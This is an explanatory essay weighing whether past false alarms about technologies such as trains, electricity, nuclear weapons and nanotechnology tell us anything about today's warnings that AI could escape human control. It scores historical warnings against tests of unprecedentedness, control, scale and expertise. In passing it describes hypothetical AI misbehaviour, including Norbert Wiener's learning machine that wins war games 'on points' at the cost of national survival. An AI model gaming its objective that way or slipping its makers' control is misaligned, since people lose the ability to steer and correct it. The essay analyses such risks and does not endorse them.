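# Past Claims of Unprecedented, Uncontrollable Technology as Evidence About AI Warnings

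## The argument from past false alarms

People have warned for centuries that new technologies would ruin or destroy society, but most of those technologies turned out to be tolerable or very good. The argument from past false alarms concludes that today's warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are probably wrong too. It mainly concerns severe warnings that AI systems could escape human control, help someone kill a very large number of people, or end humanity. Some of the people giving these warnings helped invent the technology, so the historical record has to be strong and relevant to outweigh what they say about their own field.

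The argument is common, and three new versions appeared within two days in September 2026. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, described the history of technology as "littered with apocalyptic warnings". Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, found an overblown panic behind every new invention. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has the bluntest wording and puts AI at the end of a series of panics that all proved wrong.

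Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have often warned that a new technology, or some other new danger, would bring disaster.
2. Nearly all of those warnings were false alarms.
3. Warnings about AI resemble the earlier ones in whatever respect made the earlier ones false.
4. Therefore, warnings about AI are probably false too.

A false alarm here is a warning about a danger that turned out not to exist. A warning that led people to prevent the harm doesn't count, even though nothing terrible happened. Most people who use the argument focus on listing past warnings and say very little about how closely these resemble warnings about AI, which is the point a critic would challenge most strongly.

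### Andreessen, LeCun and Mueller

The best-known version of this argument is in *Why AI Will Save the World*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He writes that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, which he describes as a social contagion that convinces people the new technology will destroy the world, or society, or both. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old press clippings of alarm about inventions. He grants that many technologies had bad outcomes, and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern and inflate it.

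But he also calls a moral panic "by its very nature irrational". If the label only fits exaggerated fears, then every past moral panic was exaggerated by definition, and somebody still has to show that the fear of AI is one. Andreessen rejects the idea of killer AI because, he says, AI is code that people own and control; it isn't alive and has no goals, so it can't decide to kill anyone. That argument doesn't depend on whether past warnings came true. He also says readers should discount what some of the warners say because universities, think tanks and media outlets pay them. Fortune (2023) noted that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in, so by his own rule readers should discount what he says too.

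Two weeks later, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI, used the argument at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The debate was about whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and LeCun's fellow laureate Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. LeCun pointed out that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once believed train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years earlier.

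His main argument, though, was that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe, as he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, in an interview before the debate. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one yet. He also said that if engineers find they can't make an AI system safe, they won't build it. He gave the example of the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which their backers dropped as too dangerous. This example fits poorly with the trains and the printing press, because on LeCun's own account the people who worried about nuclear cars were right. He has kept to his general view since then. In the interview published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects people to keep directing AI systems even when the systems are better than they are at solving problems.

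In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) treats AI as the latest object of a long habit of alarm, after threats that included gas warfare, nuclear war and terrorism. As each threat subsided, he argues, the alarmists moved on to another. He also mocks the habit of giving odds. Someone who says that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim, if the decade passes quietly, to have been "90 percent right".

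He has a point that a single 10 percent forecast is nearly impossible to discredit. But this also means that a decade without the predicted disaster would be only weak evidence against it, because such a decade has a 90 percent chance of happening if the forecast is sound and a 100 percent chance if there was never any danger.

Mueller then approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This has the same problem as LeCun's example of nuclear cars. To the extent that restraint prevented a disaster, the danger was real and the warning was not a false alarm.

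The three men also base the resemblance premise on different common factors. Andreessen points to contagion among the public, Mueller to the temperament of people who sound alarms, and LeCun to the way engineers work. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Showing that newspapers exaggerate, for instance, would not establish whether engineers can make AI safe.

### Four terms from probability

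A smoke alarm is enough to introduce the few terms needed to weigh this evidence. Suppose the alarm in a block of flats has gone off forty times in ten years, there was a fire on two of those occasions, and it goes off again tonight.

The forty earlier alarms are the reference class, the set of past cases to which a resident compares the new one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, which here is two in forty, or 5 percent. A resident who knows nothing else can reasonably take 5 percent as her prior, the probability she gives to a fire before weighing further evidence. Then she opens the door and smells smoke. Suppose people in the corridor smell smoke in 80 percent of real fires and in 10 percent of false alarms, mostly from burnt toast. The smell is then eight times as probable if there is a fire as if there isn't, so its likelihood ratio is eight.

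To combine the two, she turns the prior into odds and multiplies by eight. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, which become 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30 percent.

Now suppose that eight of the forty alarms, including both for real fires, happened at night. If the resident compares tonight's alarm with the earlier night alarms alone, the base rate is two in eight, or 25 percent, and the same smell of smoke raises the probability of a fire to about 73 percent. The estimate has changed only because she picked a different reference class. She could defend either choice, since the night alarms are more like tonight's but there are only eight of them. Much of the dispute over AI is likewise about which past cases to compare it with.

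The example also shows the difference between lowering a probability and dismissing a claim. Thirty-eight false alarms are a good reason to put the chance of a fire at 5 percent instead of 90, but not to put it at zero or stay in bed without checking for smoke. The conclusion of the argument from past false alarms includes the word "probably", so at best it justifies lowering the probability. People who use the argument often go further. CSIS, for example, calls the existential threat from AI nonsense with no basis in fact, which a list of earlier mistakes cannot establish.

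### Unreliable warners, safe technologies and "this time is different"

People who make the argument tend to slide between separate claims, and each would show something different about AI if it were true.

If people who warn about technology sound the alarm about equally often whether or not there is a danger, then a warning has a likelihood ratio of about one and should leave the listener's probability of danger roughly unchanged. In the same way, a fire alarm that goes off at random doesn't make a fire less likely. A warning should lower the probability only if the warners sound the alarm more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. Their unreliability is therefore a reason not to believe in the danger on their word alone, but it doesn't weaken any evidence they present.

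It also matters who "the warners" are, since a newspaper columnist frightened of trains has little in common with a computer scientist frightened of his own research. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) applies the track-record test only to experts who have spent a decade warning about AI. He reaches the opposite conclusion, that they were repeatedly right and the sceptics were wrong. Whether he scores them fairly is a question about AI forecasting in particular. But if we judge people who raise alarms by their track records, we should judge people who offer reassurance the same way. LeCun, for example, bet in a 2023 interview with The Hub that language models of the ChatGPT type would disappear within five years, that is, by 2028.

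The claim that new technologies rarely cause catastrophe doesn't depend on whether anyone warned about them. It is the most useful version of the argument for a sceptic because, if true, it directly sets a low prior for AI, which warners then need strong evidence to overcome. Its weakness is the choice of reference class. Amar Bhidé, in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, argues that AI is less like nuclear weapons than like telephony or vaccines, which developed gradually and in many places at once. Someone who accepts this comparison will start from a very low prior, unlike someone who thinks nuclear weapons are the closer match.

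Another claim is that people have said "this time is different" many times before. A claim of unprecedentedness holds that a technology differs so much from all earlier ones that past experience is no guide to it. Warners often rely on such claims to argue that the base rate of false alarms doesn't apply. If people said the same of many technologies that proved ordinary, the claim alone should not persuade anyone. Some evidence suggests that they did. Kitson cites newspapers of the 1940s that described the first electronic computers as a controlled monster that might soon be the monster in control.

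Past false alarms don't show that AI is ordinary. The way to check Bengio's claim that AI could design better versions of itself is to look at the machines. The claim could be true of later computers even if it was false of those of the 1970s.

The history is also less one-sided than the clippings suggest. A different Mueller, Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, thinks the existential fear of AI is largely misplaced. But according to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, in four decades of studying information technology policy he had never seen a technology treated as a harbinger of doom until the recent debates about human-level AI. This is one expert's recollection of one field, and his career doesn't cover the 1940s or the invention of nuclear weapons. Still, it fits with one of LeCun's examples, in which Socrates feared for people's memories rather than their survival.

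### One failed warning or a general tendency

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known objection in 2024, in reply to a social media thread about historical fears of coffee. (LeCun has also made the coffee comparison, as algon33 recalls in *The doomers were right*.) Alexander called the argument the "coffeepocalypse" and objected that a single failed warning proves almost nothing. Everybody already knew that people had sometimes worried about harmless things. We would expect to hear of another example whether or not AI is dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. He compared the argument to reasoning that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

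Alexander then looks for a better version of the argument. If the coffee example only shows that warnings can be wrong, it refutes only people who are 100 percent certain of doom, and few are. A stronger reading is that the example is meant to remind readers of many other panics, which together suggest a general tendency to worry too much. He thinks this could work in principle, but someone would have to show that people overestimate dangers more often than they underestimate them. His counterexamples include tobacco and leaded petrol, where people worried too little and many were harmed. He suspects that nobody has counted the errors in each direction and that doing so may be impossible.

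How an example was chosen matters too. Alexander says the coffee example might shift his view slightly if someone had drawn it at random from everything people ever worried about, but should hardly shift it if someone went looking for worries that proved unfounded. The critic Alan Jacobs made a similar complaint in the margins of Andreessen's essay, asking where the Pessimists Archive includes people who correctly predicted bad outcomes.

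Alexander finds the same flaw on his own side, where people cite one sceptic's mistake, which proves as little as one false alarm. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The objection defeats the argument in the coffee thread, but not those of Andreessen, LeCun and Mueller, who offer lists of examples and clearly mean to show a tendency. However, none of the three counts how many past warnings proved right or wrong, and a count might not turn out as they expect. algon33 goes through the usual examples and finds that many of the things people warned about did happen: machines put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses bred revolutionaries. The same post concedes that the warners overstated the damage and missed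 most of the benefits, so even a careful scorer will have trouble deciding which of these cases were false alarms.

### What a judge of the argument has to settle

Each of these questions depends to some extent on the answers to the ones above it.

1. Which past warnings belong on the list, and which are too unlike the warnings about AI to count?
2. How did each one come out? Was it a false alarm, did people avert a real harm, or is the matter still open?
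3. How far does a given number of failed warnings lower the probability that the next one is true?
4. Who made the list, and what kinds of case had little chance of getting onto it?
5. How many of the warnings are independent of one another, and how many repeat a single mistake?
6. Does the danger from AI work in a way that the earlier dangers did not?
7. How have earlier warnings about AI itself turned out?
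8. What probability remains after all this, and is it high enough to justify doing something?

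## Choosing which past warnings belong on the list

A warning that AI could destroy humanity belongs with past warnings about new technologies, warnings about computers, scientists' warnings about their own fields, and predictions that the world is about to end. These groups have different track records, so the base rate depends on which group the reader counts.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira are harmed by the move, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. Both statistics can be true, but a doctor deciding whether to send an English patient with tuberculosis to Madeira would draw opposite conclusions from them. In the smoke alarm example, the night alarms were a subset of all the alarms, which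 was some reason to prefer them. Here neither group contains the other. The most useful evidence would be what happened to English people with tuberculosis who moved there, but there may have been only three of them, or none.

Philosophers had usually treated this as a problem for frequency definitions of probability. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that every account of probability informative enough to guide action faces a version of it. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are always conditional. The patient has no single probability of recovering, only a probability given that he is English, another given that he has tuberculosis, and another given both. This removes the question of which probability is the true one, but the doctor still has to choose which facts to use.

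*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer that groups its customers badly will find out from the claims they file. Nobody can check a choice of reference class for AI this way, because there is only one case to predict.

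Someone compiling a list of past warnings can still state a rule for inclusion before checking how the warnings turned out, and then see how much the list depends on that rule. People who publish lists of past panics rarely do this. CSIS includes a 1964 announcement in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings from the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain four billion people. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming in one series of predictions about industrial technology, with the fear of AI as the latest. But overpopulation and famine are odd to include. People who predicted mass starvation were wrong largely because they underestimated how much technology would improve farming, so their mistake is hardly an example of exaggerating the power of an invention.

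### Four tests for inclusion

To get onto the list at all, a warning should be about a technology. Four further tests ask how closely it resembles the severe warnings about AI:

- Unprecedentedness: the warner said past experience was no guide to the technology.
- Control: the warner said people would be unable to direct it or stop it.
- Scale: the warner predicted harm to a whole society or to humanity, and not just to the people who used the technology or lived near it.
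- Expertise: the warner had built or studied the technology, or the science behind it.

None of the tests asks whether the warning came true. If one did, whoever made the list could decide the result in advance.

Someone who believes the warnings about AI could still tailor the list, adding tests until no earlier warning passed and then claiming that AI has no precedent. So each test needs a reason. The unprecedentedness and control tests pick out the two claims that sceptics say people have made many times before. The scale test excludes warnings that a machine will injure its users, because such a fear is little evidence of how well people judge threats to everyone. Expertise matters because someone who understands the technology can better tell a real danger from an imaginary one.

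These tests also suit only one version of the argument from past false alarms, the one about how often knowledgeable people have wrongly called a technology new, uncontrollable and catastrophic. Andreessen's claim is about fear spreading among the public, so the fears of ordinary newspaper readers are the right evidence for it, and the expertise test would wrongly exclude them.

### Coffee, trains, electricity and the Large Hadron Collider

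Coffee is the weakest candidate for the list, because nobody seems to have thought that it would escape human control. The best-known official attack on it in England came in December 1675, when Charles II ordered the coffee houses to close because he thought people were spreading sedition in them. He was more worried about the conversation than the drink, and he withdrew the order within a fortnight.

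Trains and electricity are more promising candidates. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorians did have alarming ideas about trains. Doctors speculated in medical journals that the jarring motion and new speeds could injure the brain and cause fits of madness, perhaps long after the journey. Newspapers spread stories of railway madmen attacking other passengers, and some by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage.

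The doctors' warnings about train travel have much in common with what people now call a moral panic, including a scientific theory that sounded plausible at the time. The doctors also thought that the speed was new to the human body. But they were worried about individual passengers and knew more about brains than about locomotives, so their warnings fail the tests of control, scale and expertise.

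Some of the fear of electricity was reasonable. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched a line that was supposed to carry a low voltage and died in the overhead wires above a New York street, in front of a crowd. New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their cables. The most famous person to warn about electricity was Thomas Edison, who campaigned against the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse and arranged public electrocutions of animals to make his point. Edison passes the expertise test, but he also had a great deal of money in direct current, so his case shows that experts can have a motive to frighten people. However, he was warning that alternating current would kill people who touched it, which is true of both kinds of current at high voltage. No one seems to have found a serious person who predicted that trains or electricity would end the world.

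In 2008, a few months before the Large Hadron Collider was due to start at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, a man in Hawaii went to court to stop it. He alleged that the particle accelerator might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. That warning easily passes the scale test, and nobody could switch off a growing black hole. He also thought the collisions would be something new, but CERN's physicists pointed out that cosmic rays constantly hit the earth and other bodies with at least as much energy, and the earth has survived.

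The warning about the collider meets every criterion except expertise. The man who sued over it had a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine, while the specialists in particle physics and relativity who examined the question agreed that there was no danger. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

These examples of amateurs' fears and fears about small harms show that people are nervous about new things, which hardly anyone disputes. They provide very little information about what happens when experts predict a catastrophe, so we need different cases for that.

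### Ellul, von Neumann, Anders and Wiener

Between 1954 and 1960, four well-known writers argued that technology had become something new and that humans were losing control of it, but they disagreed about what was new and what was getting out of control.

Jacques Ellul, a French historian of institutions and lay theologian, published *La Technique* in 1954. It appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. By technique he meant much more than machines, and he included advertising, policing and office management. He defined it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at" in every field of human activity that have absolute efficiency for their time (quoted in *Autonomous Technology* by the political theorist Langdon Winner, 1977).

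Ellul thought that custom and religion kept the techniques of earlier societies within limits, whereas modern technique "obeys its own laws" and has broken with all tradition. In his view it drives itself because people routinely adopt whichever method is most efficient, so nobody is really choosing any more. He predicted a loss of freedom, writing that there can be "no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy". His warning passes the scale test if losing freedom counts as harm to a whole society, but he did not predict that everyone would die.

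It seems right to fail Ellul on expertise, because he had not worked on any of the weapons or computers of his day. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* reports that the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt joked that Ellul's pessimism came from being "brought up mainly on a diet of printed paper". Watson-Watt, an optimist, had grown up among wood shavings and iron filings. The joke is a little unfair, since so much of what Ellul meant by technique is administration and propaganda, and a historian of institutions may know more about those than an engineer.

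John von Neumann was a mathematician who had contributed to the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, designed a computer that was key to building the hydrogen bomb, and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?*, published in *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) wrote that the world was entering a crisis because the earth was too small.

Von Neumann argued that machines had become much faster since the eighteenth century, while human reaction times and habits had hardly changed. People had therefore used the extra speed mainly to do larger things in the same amount of time, and their economic and political units had grown accordingly. This growth absorbed the tensions that technology created as long as there was more territory to expand into, but by the 1950s it was reaching the limits of the planet. He thought nuclear weapons would soon make existing nations as unstable in war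 as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

He wrote that technology is "neutral all through" and will serve any purpose, and he didn't think machines were acting by themselves. But he thought nobody could control technology's progress. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that governments cannot ban the harmful ones for long. Only a worldwide authority could enforce a ban, and by the time one existed, the world would already have solved its political problems. He applied the same reasoning to the weather. He noted that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and he expected people to be able to alter the climate deliberately within a few decades, including as a weapon. His warning therefore passes the control test only partly. A technology that no government can stop others from developing is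 out of control in one sense, but a person still decides whether to use it.

Von Neumann had also noticed the problem with saying that this time is different. He conceded that war had seemed too destructive to fight several times before and had happened anyway, but wrote that the danger now seemed "real rather than apparent". Yet he also drew hope from the past, writing that humanity had faced similar tests before and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through". So one of the people most qualified to call a danger unprecedented did not think this made past experience useless.

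In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (The Obsolescence of Man), from 1956, the philosopher Günther Anders described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. A person can picture and grieve over one death, perhaps ten, but not the millions of deaths that a small group of people can now cause by building and dropping a bomb. Anders thought that imagination and conscience had always restrained people, but had now fallen too far behind what people could make to do so.

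Anders thought the bomb was new because it could kill humanity as a whole. He also denied that it was a mere tool, because its effects would destroy any purpose someone might use it for. His warning meets the criteria for unprecedentedness and scale, and it meets the one for control if control requires understanding what one is doing. Like Ellul, he had no inside knowledge of the technology, but most of his claims about the bomb concern the people who have it, and an engineer would be no better placed to judge those claims.

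Norbert Wiener's warning is the closest to the ones people give today. He was a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was a checkers program that learned by comparing the games it had won with those it had lost and adjusting the weight it gave each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener said that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

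The danger Wiener described is that machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing. People may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but this can happen long after the machine has finished. Wiener compared this with a driver who sees an obstacle too late to stop. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

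His more serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the games didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener was already dealing with a version of the argument from past false alarms. The novelist Samuel Butler had suggested in the nineteenth century that machines might take control of mankind, and Wiener complained that people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" on the grounds that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He answered that Butler's machines had only had power, while the newer ones could also do a certain amount of thinking and communicating, so assumptions that had been safe for the old machines no longer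 held. His warning passes all four tests, and because he gave a reason why the newer machines were unprecedented, that claim can be checked.

### Winner's survey

Winner collected more cases of this kind before the present argument about AI began. He uses "autonomous technology" as a general label for every claim that technology is somehow out of human control. He found such claims in the work of physicists, economists, biologists, novelists and philosophers from the early nineteenth century onwards, and was puzzled that so many intelligent people believed something that seemed, on the surface, "patently bizarre".

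His explanation is that several comfortable assumptions no longer held: that people understood what they had made, that they controlled it, and that it was neutral until someone put it to good or bad use. Most people understand very little of the technology they depend on, and large systems such as weapons programmes and road networks seem to grow under their own momentum. Winner therefore treats the complaints as symptoms of a real problem, but he does not accept that machines have a will.

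Only some of his examples can go on a list of warnings. Many are fiction, such as E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", about an underground civilisation that depends entirely on its Machine. Forster wasn't making a forecast that we could score. Other examples only describe the present. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, looking back on his career, wrote that the spread of technical civilisation had gone far beyond any human control, whether one called it progress or danger. His claim passes the tests of unprecedentedness, control and expertise, but he didn't say that anything terrible would happen.

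The most uncomfortable entry is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. In his memoirs, Speer wrote that Hitler had been the first person able to use modern technology to multiply crime. He also quoted his Nuremberg testimony, in which he had warned that another great war would destroy human civilisation and that nothing could stop unleashed technology and science from completing the destruction. Speer had trained as an architect, but he had run the arms production of a major power, so he at least partly passes the expertise test and easily passes the others. He also had a strong reason to blame technology, as Winner observes. We can use the four tests to judge whether a warning is similar to those about AI, but not whether the person giving it was honest.

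Winner also complained that "one observer after another" was discovering technology and announcing it as new, although medieval Europe had already been a sophisticated technological society that changed fairly quickly. He quoted critics who rejected the idea of runaway machines. The political theorist George Kateb thought that fear of the machine was among the stalest emotions of modern life. Seymour Melman, who studied the arms industry, objected that men can be captives only of other men, and that blaming weapons distracts from the officials who order them. Melman's objection would also apply to some warnings about AI, particularly those about what governments or companies might do with it.

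Winner's book is from 1977, so later cases have to come from elsewhere. The one that people most often compare with AI is "grey goo". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could copy themselves, and warned that they might spread out of control and consume living things. In the 2000s, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned of a nanotechnology arms race and wanted a single international body to control development. Drexler had done more than anyone to found the field, and he seems to pass all four tests. However, the machines he described didn't exist, and prominent chemists doubted that they could. This raises the question of how much anyone can know about a technology that nobody has built. The question applies equally to people who warn about AI systems far more capable than today's and to people who say that such systems will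 be safe.

### Are predictions of world war about technology?

Mueller's examples of cosmic alarmism come mostly from the history of international relations. He quotes a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. He also quotes three warnings from the years around the end of the Second World War. H. G. Wells announced that the end of life was close and unavoidable. The ambassador Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union as certain as anything in this world. The historian Arnold Toynbee thought that the wars of the West were growing steadily worse and had not yet reached their climax. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1979 that a strategic nuclear war was coming and that nothing could be done to prevent it. The journalist Jonathan Schell's 1982 best-seller, *The Fate of the Earth*, said that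 people would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons. Mueller also includes fears of a rising Japan, of China and of terrorism.

Most of these warnings have little to do with technology. Grew's prediction was about relations between two countries and didn't depend on what weapons they had. Toynbee was extending a trend. Wells mentions no cause in the passage Mueller quotes, and Japan alarmed Americans mostly because of its economy. Mueller connects the prime minister's remark with the chemical weapons of the First World War, which armies hardly used in the Second, but in the words he quotes, the prime minister mentions only war.

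That leaves Morgenthau and Schell. Morgenthau predicted a war fought with a particular technology, but his reason was that the international system was too unstable to last. Schell wrote about the weapons themselves. He thought they had made human extinction possible for the first time, but his main point was that people could still choose to abolish them, so his warning fails the control test.

None of this refutes Mueller, whose claim is about a type of person, and Grew is as good an example of that type as Wiener. But Mueller would have to show that the people who warn about AI are of that type. Morgenthau's mistake about the stability of the Cold War is hardly evidence about the temperament of a computer scientist who spent decades building neural networks and became alarmed only recently.

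### How the list changes

The verdicts so far are below. "Partly" marks the two cases in which a warner meets the test only on a generous reading. This list omits the warnings about famine and overpopulation, and those from Grew, Toynbee and others, because they are not about a technology.

| Warning | Unprecedentedness | Control | Scale | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee houses | no | no | no | no |
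| Trains and madness | yes | no | no | no |
| Edison on alternating current | no | no | no | yes |
| Large Hadron Collider | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Morgenthau on nuclear war | no | yes | yes | no |
| Schell on nuclear weapons | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ellul on technique | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Anders on the bomb | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Heisenberg on technical civilisation | yes | yes | no | yes |
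| Speer on technology and war | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Von Neumann on a finite earth | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Wiener on learning machines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Drexler on grey goo | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If "partly" counts as a pass, adding and removing tests has the following effects.

| Tests applied | Warnings left | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None, but it must be about a technology | 13 | |
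| Scale | 9 | Coffee, trains, Edison and Heisenberg go |
| Scale and control | 8 | Schell goes |
| Scale, control and unprecedentedness | 7 | Morgenthau goes |
| All four | 4 | The collider, Ellul and Anders go |
| All except scale | 5 | Heisenberg returns |
| All except control | 4 | No change from all four |
| All except unprecedentedness | 4 | No change from all four |
| All except expertise | 7 | The collider, Ellul and Anders return |

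The thirteen cases are ones that people tend to bring up, so the totals don't estimate anything about history. It is more useful to look at which tests remove cases. The scale and expertise tests remove most of them, including all the popular ones. The unprecedentedness test removes few, because ten of the thirteen warners claimed their technology was unprecedented, and it removes no more once the other three tests have been applied. It seems that people who predict a technological catastrophe nearly always say that the technology is unlike anything before it, as Winner complained, so anyone who says this about AI should expect to have to explain why.

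Four warnings remain on the list, those by Speer, von Neumann, Wiener and Drexler. If "partly" counts as a fail, only Wiener's and Drexler's remain. Even Wiener's is doubtful, because he was writing about machines that learn, four years after artificial intelligence got its name. If it was an early warning about AI, it belongs in the track record of AI warnings, not on a list of warnings about other technologies.

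Limiting the list to warnings that resemble the ones about AI weakens arguments on both sides. A sceptic who starts with coffee and trains loses nearly the whole list, and no one can calculate a useful base rate from four cases, let alone two. But at least one serious expert did give such a warning about earlier technologies, although people who worry about AI sometimes claim that none ever did. Von Neumann, who knew as much about nuclear weapons and computers as anyone alive at the time, thought their combined effects might be more than the world could survive, and civilisation is still here seventy years later, whatever the reason.

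### The dataset nobody has built

A hand-picked list of thirteen warnings is a poor substitute for a systematic one. In 2023 one participant in the debate about AI risk proposed spending up to $20,000 to hire researchers to compile, ideally within about two months, a dataset of past claims that a new technology would lead to catastrophe. The proposal came from frustration that sceptics kept saying panic about technology was constant and always mistaken, and that several people who worked on AI safety had been unable to point to any data on the question.

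Besides names and dates, the proposal included whether several of the people working on the technology believed it was dangerous, and whether the people giving the warning were also building it. Both are versions of the expertise test, and the first is stricter because it would distinguish a lone dissenter from a divided profession. The proposal also included the quality of the reasoning, judged by whether the claim could have survived a little scrutiny at the time.

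As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a dataset. Andreessen's source, the Pessimists Archive, does not record these variables. Winner's book covers more serious writers, but he was studying an idea and had no reason to count or score cases.

Quality of reasoning would be the hardest variable to score, because scorers would know how the warnings turned out even if researchers hid the warners' names. Anyone who reads the Victorian doctors' theory that trains could drive passengers mad already knows it was wrong, and will probably judge the reasoning more harshly than a careful reader would have at the time.

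## Judging how each past warning came out

Anyone who scores an old warning already knows that the world is still here, so it is tempting to mark every prediction of disaster as wrong. CSIS does this with its whole list of past panics. A fairer scorer would decide what each verdict requires before looking at the cases. Five verdicts seem to be enough:

- Fulfilled: the harm happened, at about the size the warner predicted and for about the reason the warner gave.
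- Partly fulfilled: the harm happened, but it was much smaller than the warner predicted or came about in another way.
- Averted: the danger was real, and people prevented the harm by acting on the warning. This verdict needs evidence of what would have happened otherwise, ideally from places where nobody acted.
- False alarm: the danger did not exist. A quiet outcome isn't enough to establish this, because a real danger can also fail to strike.
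- Unresolved: the warner set no date, or the date or the conditions for the harm have not arrived.

Sometimes a calculation settles the matter early. The essay *On AI Doom* describes how Manhattan Project scientists worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and mostly stopped worrying.

Many warnings contain several claims, for example that a technology will arrive by a certain year, that it will be deadly, and that nobody will be able to stop it. Each claim needs to be judged separately, since some may turn out right and others wrong.

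### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most careful scoring of this kind comes from public health and the environment. Critics of the precautionary principle, which says that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it, often complain that it leads to rules against imaginary risks. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked whether the risks in the critics' examples were in fact imaginary. Hansen and Tickner returned to the question in 2013 for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which explains the method and lists every case.

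The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "false positives", "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false positive, most of which came from a few authors.

To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions. First, regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for instance with a ban or a warning label. Second, later evidence gave scientists "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, the researchers looked first to international panels such as those of the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and to journal articles if there was nothing else.

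The cases on their list divide as follows.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | There is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Someone raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and ignored others | Nuclear power |
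| Risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted against a risk that did not exist | Saccharin |

Of the 88 warnings that critics had cited as examples of needless worry, only 4 were actually false alarms. Another 28 were about real risks, including the thinning of the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

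Swine flu is the clearest of the four genuine cases. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the Spanish flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare neurological disease.

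Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, including in countries with no comparable vaccination programme, and 160 million Americans went unvaccinated. The vaccine is therefore unlikely to be the reason the harm did not occur. Comparisons like this can distinguish a false alarm from an averted harm.

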